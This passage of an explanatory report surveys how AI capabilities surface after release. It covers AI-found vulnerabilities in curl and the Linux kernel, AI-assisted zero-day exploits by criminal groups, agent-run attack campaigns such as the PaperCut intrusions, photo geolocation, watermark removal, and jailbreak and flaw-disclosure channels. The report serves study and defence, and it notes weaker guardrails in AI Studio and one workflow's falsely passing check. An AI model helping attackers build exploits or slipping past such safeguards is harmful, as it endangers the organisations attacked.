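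This evidence also has weaknesses. A person may have chosen the program, picked out the suspicious code and told the model what kind of mistake to look for. The flaw may also be new but closely resemble a public one, which is a strong hint if the model was shown it. Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. He reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that whenever the project announces a set of fixes, researchers give them to their models and search for similar mistakes.

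Researchers usually don't report failed attempts. Suppose 50 researchers each try a model once on a program, and each has a 2% chance of finding a flaw. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them will find one. An announced success proves that the model can find such a flaw, but someone who reads only the announcement can't tell whether the model succeeds 2% of the time or 90%.

### Heelan's search of the Linux kernel

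In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3, a released model, on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network. He reports his failures as well as the vulnerability he found.

Heelan had already found one flaw in ksmbd by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. The flaw was a use-after-free, which means the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what goes into that memory after its release may be able to take over the program.

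He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, selected to include everything needed to understand the flaw. He also explained what ksmbd does, told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools or scaffold. He ran the same request 100 times, tried two of Anthropic's models for comparison, and then gave o3 a harder version with about 12,000 lines.

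| Model and amount of code | Runs out of 100 that found the known flaw |
|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 |

In the first test, o3 reported no bug in 66 runs and produced eight correct reports and 28 false alarms, or three to four false alarms for every correct report. These counts add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain. He saw a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

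While reading the output of the harder test, Heelan found a report of a use-after-free he hadn't known about. When a user logs off on one connection, ksmbd releases the user's record, even though a second connection may still be using it. Spotting the mistake requires working out how two connections can share a session. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, links its entry for the flaw to fixes in the kernel's code.

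Heelan contributed a lot to this result by choosing the software, the type of flaw and the code that o3 would read. The new flaw involved the same user record as the flaw he had found by hand, and a reader commented under his post that the similarity was unsurprising. But o3 still had to find the new flaw by reading the code, since no public description of it existed.

Heelan also had to recognise the one good report among the bad ones, and he puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. An expert who needed half an hour to dismiss each false report would spend 25 hours for each real flaw. Heelan replied to the commenter that a model can produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if there is a way to verify its answers. Without a way to verify them, someone who couldn't read kernel code would have had little use for o3's output.

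Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw released the user record and then cleared the reference to it. The new report made him realise that this was not enough, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. When he reread o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that some had made the same mistake and others had avoided it.

A pre-release test could easily miss this ability because the hit rates are so low. At 8% per run, ten runs have a 57% chance of producing at least one hit. At 1%, the rate for the longer code, the chance is 10%.

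### Finds confirmed by curl's maintainers

Stenberg's posts about curl give an unusually full account of what happened as more people began using AI to search for flaws. The program has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, and researchers had examined it heavily for years.

In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that three AI tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers. One entry in curl's vulnerability records credits Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research with finding a flaw in versions going back to 7.62.0, and Stenberg with fixing it. The entry confirms that the flaw was real, but doesn't record how much Rogers relied on his tools to find it.

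Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have existed for decades. According to Stenberg, AI tools are significantly better than traditional ones. They can detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes, and they can check code for platforms where his project can't run its usual analysers.

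By early May 2026, curl had published 188 CVEs in total. By November, its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 alone, and every report they had received in recent months showed signs of AI use. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and more than 20 other projects reported similar trends in an informal poll described in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

The maintainers' confirmations are strong evidence that people using AI tools can find subtle mistakes in mature code. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, because people reporting bugs rarely say which one they used. As of May, curl had rated every vulnerability since its last high-severity CVE, in October 2023, as low or medium. Either the tools were missing the most serious flaws or few remained after so much scrutiny.

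### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic discovered before general release that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software vulnerabilities. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it had used the model over the previous few weeks to identify thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* mentions a 27-year-old bug that could crash the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

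Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could start fixing flaws before others had a similar tool. The model's ability to exploit flaws worried Anthropic more than the number it found. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine these into complete attacks. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them, according to SecureWorld.

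Anthropic detected this early largely because it had the model search real software for new flaws. A test with a fixed set of problems stops being informative once a model solves them all, but a search of real software has no such limit. The search also needs no answer key, because testers can check whether a suspected flaw crashes the program or an exploit takes control of it. According to SecureWorld, the model needed no human help after an initial prompt, so the test resembled what a user with an agent could do after release.

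Anthropic also knew what to look for, because by then researchers had used released models to find software flaws, and Anthropic had seen attackers use Claude to exploit weaknesses in real networks. Discoveries made after one model's release can therefore help a developer design the tests for the next.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. OODA Loop reproduces this finding in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Since 2023, AISI's tests had moved from chat questions to hacking puzzles and then to simulated multi-step attacks. Its result supports Anthropic's account of the model's general hacking ability, but doesn't verify the thousands of flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues,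 gives technical details for only some of them.

Anthropic's programme had offered Stenberg access to Mythos, but he never received it, and someone else scanned curl for him instead. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were limitations that curl already documented, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence of a significant advance over earlier AI tools.

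His test was hard because the earlier tools had already removed many of the easier bugs. AISLE was also unsurprised by the result. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that curl's easy bugs are "long gone" and that the rest are in places such as old protocols and forgotten code. A single scan can also miss many bugs. By late May, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities pending for its next release, and only one of them came from the Mythos scan.

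The scan tested whether Mythos could find flaws in curl, but Anthropic was most concerned about its ability to build complete attacks. Mythos could be only slightly better than other tools at finding flaws and still be far better at building attacks. Stenberg also cautions that he can speak for only one program.

### False reports

Curl's maintainers had dealt with false vulnerability reports for years, and the five "confirmed" flaws that were reduced to one are a small example. Models make it easy to write a convincing report of a vulnerability that doesn't exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving about two security reports a week and that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop". By early July, only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. In slides from early 2026, he estimated that 30% to 70%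 of submissions were junk and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

The curl project had been paying for genuine reports since 2019, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a model produced. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January. The quality of submissions improved in March. By late April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were genuine, a share at least as high as in 2024.

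Ending the bounty may have raised the share of genuine reports by discouraging people who were only after money, but it can't explain why the number of genuine flaws reported also rose. If the number of reports doubles and the genuine share triples, from 5% to 15%, maintainers confirm six times as many vulnerabilities. Better tools and more people who know how to use them are a much more likely cause of the increase.

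Stenberg says that invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026. The current difficulty is that models find real defects and exaggerate their importance. In November, a free Anthropic service called OSS Scanner, which checks important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch, each with a file that reproduced the problem. This is how the maintainers judged them, alongside the claims from the Mythos scan in May:

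| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Not a bug, or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

OSS Scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a real vulnerability in only 11%. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. One report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it was meant to remove.

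Even when a reporter shows that a strange sequence of commands makes curl misbehave, the maintainers have to decide whether any real application would use that sequence before they call the bug a vulnerability. By November, they had started to treat some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs instead of low-severity vulnerabilities. The 11% might have been higher under the old standard, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15% to 16% from the spring.

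A raw count of AI-found flaws is a poor measure of capability. The same batch can be counted as 45 flaws reported by the scanner, 41 real defects, or five confirmed vulnerabilities. Several people using similar models may also report the same flaw, so adding up their individual totals can count it more than once.

At the confirmation rates in the table, between 110 and 200 of 1,000 claimed vulnerabilities would be confirmed, so a total can depend heavily on who has checked it. The same rates can't be assumed for the thousands that Anthropic attributes to Mythos, because other software has had less scrutiny than curl and Anthropic may have checked many of the flaws before counting them.

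Checking reported flaws takes skilled people a long time. For each confirmed flaw, curl's maintainers write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. By October 2026 they were so overloaded that they began asking researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others could help, even though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. When models find flaws faster than people can check them, the confirmed total understates how many the models have found, and the claimed total overstates it.

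### Zero-days in the hands of attackers

Attackers have no reason to report the vulnerabilities they find to a maintainer, so outsiders often learn of them only when an investigation uncovers an attack or preparations for one. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google said this was the first such case it had identified, though there may have been others.

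Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a program that got past two-factor authentication, the check many services add after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The attackers still needed a valid username and password. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use the program against many targets at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says the maker has issued a fix.

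Google's evidence of AI use came from the program's code, which had detailed help menus, many explanatory comments like those in teaching materials, and the tidy textbook style typical of model-written Python. It also included an invented, official-looking severity score for the vulnerability, which a model might well add but a criminal would have little reason to put in a private tool.

From these signs, Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used a model to help both find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The signs are much better evidence for the second claim, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also points to the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the security rule, and models are good at noticing such contradictions, while conventional scanners look mostly for crashes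 and unsafe inputs. This makes it more plausible that a model helped find the flaw, but people find such mistakes too.

Google didn't believe the attackers had used its Gemini models. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) notes that Google didn't identify the model they did use. Unless the model is identified, nobody can ask its developer for the logs, and the developer can't compare the exploit with its own test results.

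The exploit's effect is uncertain. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that discovering the exploit "may have prevented its use", and SiliconANGLE reports that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with its use as well. The SiliconANGLE article nevertheless calls this the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, a stronger claim than Google makes.

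Google has also seen attackers try to make models better at finding vulnerabilities. Some experimented with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 vulnerability cases collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The add-on steers the model towards flaws it might otherwise miss. If such a system finds a zero-day, the people who compiled the cases deserve part of the credit.

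In its own cases, Anthropic has logs of what Claude did but less independent confirmation of the flaws. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two computer students, set up agents to search for flaws day and night. The agents examined the software of security products and network devices, identified possible flaws and wrote code to exploit them. They tested the code on copies of these systems in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked. Anthropic says that one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

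Anthropic doesn't say how many of the dozen possible vulnerabilities passed the laboratory test, so some may not be genuine. If the group's agents reported false vulnerabilities at the same rate as the two scans of curl, only one or two would be genuine. The true share could be much higher, because the group kept only exploits that had worked, and few of these products have had as much public scrutiny as curl.

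The flaws that the group validated in its laboratory were in a major security product, and Anthropic doesn't report that the product's maker confirmed them. The group also developed working exploits for several families of network and security devices. Anthropic saw the group try to attack the same kinds of devices at government organisations in several countries, but doesn't say whether the attacks succeeded.

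GTG-50029, the hacktivist with the stolen API keys, used a flaw in the popular publishing system WordPress against at least four live sites. The flaw let him create an administrator account without a valid password. In a single session, he worked on the exploit with Claude and had it build a test copy of the target.

Anthropic calls the flaw "previously undocumented" but doesn't say whether WordPress's developers have confirmed it or already knew about it. It says Claude helped develop the exploit, but not whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw. The case is therefore good evidence that Claude could help turn an undocumented flaw into a working attack, but weaker evidence that it could find one.

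The flaw was also only one of the ways he got into systems. He gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform through a search function its operators had left exposed. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique, although two involved previously unknown or undocumented flaws.

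## Abilities that users discovered

Ordinary users often post their discoveries within hours, while attackers keep useful ones to themselves. Most of these users aren't looking for anything dangerous. They give a model a holiday photo or a puzzle, and it does something they didn't expect.

### Why the public finds what testers miss

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a model in settings its developers never considered. Outsiders know about more subjects and try different approaches. Someone who has worked in an obscure field for years knows which questions are hard and can tell whether an answer is right, as Heelan did when he picked one real kernel flaw out of o3's many false reports. A developer can hire experts too, but has to decide in advance which fields to cover.

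Suppose one person in 100,000 would think to try a particular task. A team of 200 testers has a 0.2% chance of including such a person, while a service with 100 million users has about 1,000 of them. The public also has more time. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) mentions a red-teaming campaign on biological risks that took about 1,000 hours. A million users who each spend a minute trying a new model put in nearly 17,000 hours, though with much less skill and purpose.

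Once somebody posts a success, thousands of people can try it with their own material the same day, which shows whether the first result was a fluke. But as with zero-days, few people report their failures, so the posts don't show how often the model succeeds.

### Step-by-step prompting

One early discovery, which anyone with an account could have made, was the effect of adding a single sentence to a prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), at the University of Tokyo and Google, put "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer. They ran their main experiments through OpenAI's API on text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family.

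They prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt contained the question and the added sentence, and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt contained all of that text plus a request for the final answer. A language model generates each token using all the text so far as input, so writing down an intermediate result makes it available for the next step.

These are the scores on two sets of arithmetic word problems:

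| How the researchers asked | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| With eight solved examples that gave only the answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| With the added sentence | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| With eight solved examples that included the reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The model was the same in every row. An evaluator who only asked the questions would have measured less than a fifth of the accuracy on MultiArith that the model reached with good examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy, but not to the level reached with good examples.

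The sentence didn't help everywhere. On one test of common sense, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another, StrategyQA, it seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the model also reached 54.3% without the sentence when the researchers changed how they asked for the final answer. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so 12.7% is far worse than guessing and mostly reflects a badly worded prompt. The gain on MultiArith remained when they made the same change.

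Developers have since built this kind of reasoning into their models. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models, including o3, to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering. Users no longer need to ask for this reasoning, and much of its benefit now shows up in developers' own tests.

That closes one gap in elicitation, but OpenAI still describes the capability results in the o3 card as a lower bound. The model could also use tools while it reasoned, such as image cropping and web search, which gave users many more combinations to try.

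### Finding where a photo was taken

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. By the next day, people were giving o3 photos and asking where the photos had been taken, according to TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) and BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025). The model could zoom in on blurry details, search the web and work out the city, and sometimes the restaurant or bar, from subtle clues.

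The system card reports no test of this ability. OpenAI did test two other risks from images. One was identifying a person in a photo, which o3 correctly refused to do in every ordinary test and 95% of adversarial ones. The other was "ungrounded inference", or drawing conclusions the image can't support, such as a stranger's job. A correct guess at a location fits neither category, because it identifies a place, not a person, and is a privacy risk because the image does support it.

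The ability to work out where a photo was taken wasn't entirely new. *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports that TechCrunch found the older GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* suggests that an example in OpenAI's own launch announcement set off the trend. If so, OpenAI already knew that o3 could do something similar. Users discovered how well it worked on their own photos and what that meant for their privacy.

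One user ran a more careful test than most. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player. In GeoGuessr, people work out where a street scene is. Patterson guessed better in three rounds, but o3 narrowly won on points because its guesses were closer in the other two.

Patterson also put false GPS coordinates in some of the image files. When he reminded o3 to read them, it detected that coordinates in suburban Bangkok didn't match a scene that looked like the Andes. This is good evidence that o3 was using the picture itself. Five rounds are too few to show whether Patterson or o3 is the better player, but they do show that o3 could compete with an expert.

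### What a controlled study measured

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models' ability to locate photos like those people post online. They took 500 pictures with iPhones in six parts of California, including staged selfies and views of private homes, and asked 13 models, "Where is it?" For comparison, they tested 268 people with less than six months' experience of working out locations.

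A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the distance at which California's privacy law treats location data as sensitive. On average, the reasoning models were precise 11.6% of the time with one guess and 15.0% with three. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after o3, reached 22.0% with three. Excluding Anthropic's Claude models, which often gave no address that could be checked, the reasoning models were precise about twice as often as the people.

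Luo and colleagues also devised a score, GLARE, for how much an answer narrows down the possible locations:

GLARE = 100 × [H + V × log₂(A / (π × d₅₀ × d̄))]

V is the share of photos for which the model gives a checkable address, A is the Earth's land area, and d₅₀ and d̄ are the median and mean errors. H = −V log₂ V − (1 − V) log₂(1 − V) is the information gained from knowing whether the model answers, which is zero if it always answers. Each bit of information halves the area left to search.

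The reasoning models, again excluding Claude, averaged 1,419 with one guess, which is about 14 bits when divided by the multiplier of 100. For a model that always answered, this would narrow the Earth's land down to about 8,000 square kilometres, or a circle 50 kilometres in radius. The area is still large partly because a few guesses in the wrong part of the world greatly increase the mean error.

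So the typical answer wouldn't lead a stalker to someone's door, but a stalker may have many photos of the same person. If each photo had an independent 11.6% chance of a precise guess, ten photos would have a 71% chance of producing at least one. Photos from the same street aren't independent, so the real figure could be much lower. Correct guesses would tend to cluster around one place while wrong ones scattered, which could help a stalker tell them apart.

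The models did worse on photos of homes than on photos of people in public places, and worst on photos of an identifiable person at home, so accuracy fell as the risk to privacy rose. The study compares models working alone with people working alone, so it doesn't directly measure how much a model helps a person find a location. A determined user may also get better results than the study did with its simple prompt. *GEO-Detective* (2025) uses an agent with tools for image retrieval and segmentation, and cites earlier work in which conversations over several turns often revealed more about a location than a single question did.

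OpenAI confirmed that o3 and o4-mini could work out where photos were taken, according to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*. The company told TechCrunch that visual reasoning made its tools better and that it also trains its models to refuse some requests. It had reason not to block the ability altogether, because people also use it to identify landmarks and sort old family pictures.

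More than a year later, researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes reasoning models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, as powerful tools for extracting private information from ordinary content. *GeoCloak* (2026) tries to protect the photo instead of changing the model. It uses one model to find the revealing details, edits them before the owner posts the photo, and checks whether the edits also mislead other models. This leaves the work to the photo's owner or the site that hosts it.

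### New abilities and failed restrictions

A month before the o3 trend, users found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could remove watermarks, the marks that photographers and picture agencies put on images to stop people using them without paying. Android Authority's *Gemini's image generator seems to excel at removing watermarks* (2025) reported that the model also tried to fill in the parts of the picture the watermark had covered. Users told Sherrer that it worked on images from Getty Images, a large agency (*Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos*, 2025).

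These reports show that the model could remove watermarks, but not how often it succeeded. The uplift was probably modest because dedicated watermark removers already existed. The likely harm is copyright infringement, which is very different from the dangers that developers' safety tests focus on.

It is also unclear how much of this discovery was about the model itself. Google offered the image generator only through its developer tools, and TechRadar's *Worryingly, Google Gemini's new AI image generation features can be used to* noted that one of these, AI Studio, seemed to lack the Gemini app's guardrails. If the app's guardrails would have blocked watermark removal, users had found weaker restrictions in AI Studio as well as a new ability in the model.

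The two kinds of discovery call for different responses. OpenAI knew that identifying people from photos was a risk, and had trained o3 to refuse. If a user got it to name a stranger anyway, OpenAI would need to strengthen that restriction. When users discovered that o3 could work out where a photo was taken, OpenAI first had to decide whether to restrict the ability at all, and whether to test for it before the next release.

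The difference also matters when judging pre-release testing. A jailbreak that gets a model to do something its developer already knew it could do is evidence about the safeguards. Counting it as a newly discovered capability would make the developer's capability tests look worse than they were. But a developer can claim afterwards that it already knew about an ability, so outsiders need a record from before the release, such as a system card. The o3 case suggests that a developer can also know about an ability but not think of it as a risk.

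### How a find reaches the developer

The photo trend and the watermark reports both spread publicly on X, so neither needed a formal channel. Posting on social media spreads the news quickly, but it also alerts people who want to misuse the ability, and it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problem. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the alternative as an email to the developer, which may never get a visible response and doesn't ensure a fix either.

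*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposed a better system for reporting AI flaws. More than 30 researchers were behind the proposal, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. It called for a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal and technical protection for people who follow those rules, and a central body to pass reports between companies and track each company's response. The central body matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others with similar training or design.

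In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a demonstration of the form, called FLARE-AI, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Users answer six required questions, plus any others that are relevant, and can address one report to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. FLARE-AI accepts any flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is broad enough to cover an unexpected ability such as working out where a photo was taken.

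Their survey of 12 existing reporting systems shows why they wanted a common form. The systems collected between seven and 53 pieces of information, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the reporting channels OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting problems, originally covered conventional security flaws. OpenAI's security programme has rewarded reports of 409 such flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

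The new programme suits some discoveries much better than others. Reports of hijacked agents must describe behaviour that occurs at least half the time, which excludes the rare failures that large numbers of users are especially good at finding. Jailbreaks are outside the public programme, though OpenAI sometimes runs private ones for particular dangers, including biological risks. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A general ability, such as working out where a photo was taken, would be unlikely to meet the second condition because the developer can't remove it with a simple patch.

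In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, both companies required researchers to apply and sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic had recently opened a channel for hacking-related jailbreaks that anyone could use without such an agreement.

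Barton-Cooper also describes emailing xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both authors work in AI safety research and argue for more openness. The lack of a personal reply doesn't prove that nobody read the email, but a researcher who gets no answer can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem or whether to warn others.

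### The legal risk of looking

Testing whether a model will give dangerous help usually requires asking for it, which may break the developer's terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A ban stops the work of a researcher who needs the account to continue, and researchers also worry about lawsuits.

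Researchers who look for ordinary software flaws have somewhat more protection. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced four years ago that it would stop seeking charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still close a researcher's account or sue, and it is unclear how far the policy covers someone who studies a model's harmful answers without breaking into anything.

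HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a set of promises in January that companies can adopt for AI research. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to its terms of use and support the researcher if someone else sues. The promises cover only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a shop's chatbot might have the shop's permission but not the model developer's.

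Without wider legal protection for the people who find flaws, some discoveries never reach the company that could act on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* says that many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Some laws now require developers to report incidents, but users report voluntarily, so even a small legal risk can deter them.

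## What victims and outside investigators find first

Unlike most people who discover an unexpected ability in a model, victims of an attack aren't using the model at the time. They may find a strange account on a server or their files for sale online, and neither shows whether the attacker used AI. The security companies they call can examine the damaged systems and sometimes the attacker's own machines, but they can't read the attacker's conversation with a model unless they obtain a copy.

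### Evidence without the developer's logs

Investigators have several kinds of evidence, all of which are better for establishing that someone used AI than for identifying the model.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may not identify the model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in a victim's systems | What the attacker did and when | A person, a script and an agent can all run the same command |
| An attacker's exposed server | Tools, target lists, stolen data and sometimes an agent's notes | The files may come from several models |
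| Configuration files and access keys | Which models the attacker could call | The attacker may only have tested some of them |
| Style of code | Signs that a model wrote it | Many models write in a similar style |
| Speed of the intrusion | Automation | Ordinary scripts are fast too |

The most detailed evidence comes from servers that attackers accidentally left open to the internet. In a July 2026 case, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the AI agent itself exposed the whole operation by mistake when it started a file server in its own home folder. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to look for targets, fetch exploit tools and launch attacks without human intervention.

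The attacker had also configured four other models, tested a connection to Claude Code, and apparently tried using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to develop exploits. The configuration files alone wouldn't have shown which of these ran the attacks. Some confirmation also had to come from OpenAI rather than the open folder. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some of the attacker's requests and that it had disabled a linked account.

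Session records are even better evidence. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the security company OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex agents from a compromised staging server, a machine where attackers prepare their tools. The records include the attacker's prompts, so they resemble the logs the AI developers would have.

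An access key is a strong lead unless the attacker stole it, because the company that issued it can look up the requests made with it. Google's Mandiant dealt with several such thefts in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that in one of them, a network of hijacked machines made millions of model calls in about 24 hours before the stolen credentials stopped working. Underground shops resell such access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an operation, recorded by Amazon's decoy sensors, that used stolen keys to run a model that searched for more keys.

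In May, Google concluded, partly from the style of the code, that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, but it didn't name the model. Images sometimes provide firmer evidence. In a series of suspected North Korean attacks, fake recruiters used profile photos with SynthID watermarks, which confirmed that a model had made the photos.

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used AI agents, as it was with the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The CyberWire summarises a case from September in which a criminal used agents to build and launch a mass password theft in under six hours. The agents also dealt with failures along the way, which is stronger evidence because a script can handle only the problems its author expected.

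### The PaperCut attacks

Two groups of investigators documented in unusual detail a campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. SC Media reported that PaperCut's maker issued emergency fixes on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, someone who probably spoke Russian began using those fixes to develop a new attack.

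GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to draw in attackers, had been watching one of the attacker's servers since July. In *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the security company Blackpoint Cyber describes how it found the same server after stopping an attack on a PaperCut server and tracing the activity back to a folder the attacker had left open.

The attacker created an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and broke into a real organisation in Australia at 18:39. About two hours later he had domain administrator rights there, which give control over a whole network. He started the full campaign the next morning and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, he had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

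The 26 seconds are the most striking figure but the weakest evidence of AI, because Blackpoint found a tool that could process 200 targets at once and classes it as ordinary automation. The four hours before the first break-in are more informative, because in that time the attackers compared the old software with the fixed version, wrote exploits and tested them, though a skilled person might have managed this without AI. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates* reports that security researchers wrote working exploits within 24 hours of the disclosure, but they used AI, so their speed is weak evidence of how long the work takes without it.

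Blackpoint's strongest evidence is a set of progress notes in the open folder. Several were written from the point of view of an assistant working for a user, including one about a scan "interrupted by user". The notes recorded what had failed and what to try next, so a later session could continue the work. One file sorted 291 failed attacks by cause, and other notes recorded code changes made after failures. In one case, the workflow detected a check that reported success before an attack had succeeded.

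A person was still involved. GreyNoise's timeline shows that 80 minutes after the start, the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint says the files don't show that every decision was autonomous or identify the model behind every change. In its view, the attack techniques were familiar, and AI mainly reduced the work needed to keep a large campaign going.

GreyNoise says the agents ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, which OpenAI makes, and used no OpenAI models. An investigator who relied only on the name "Codex" in the files could have wrongly blamed OpenAI's models. OpenAI's records of its own models wouldn't have contained the requests. Google was more cautious about the whole case, and TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* says only that the attacker "likely" used AI to build and test the exploits.

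The agents collected credentials from 280 of the 440 installations, but the attacker gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. The attacker hadn't followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so the 3% figure isn't a good measure of what the agents could do. A web firewall defeated the attack on at least one target.

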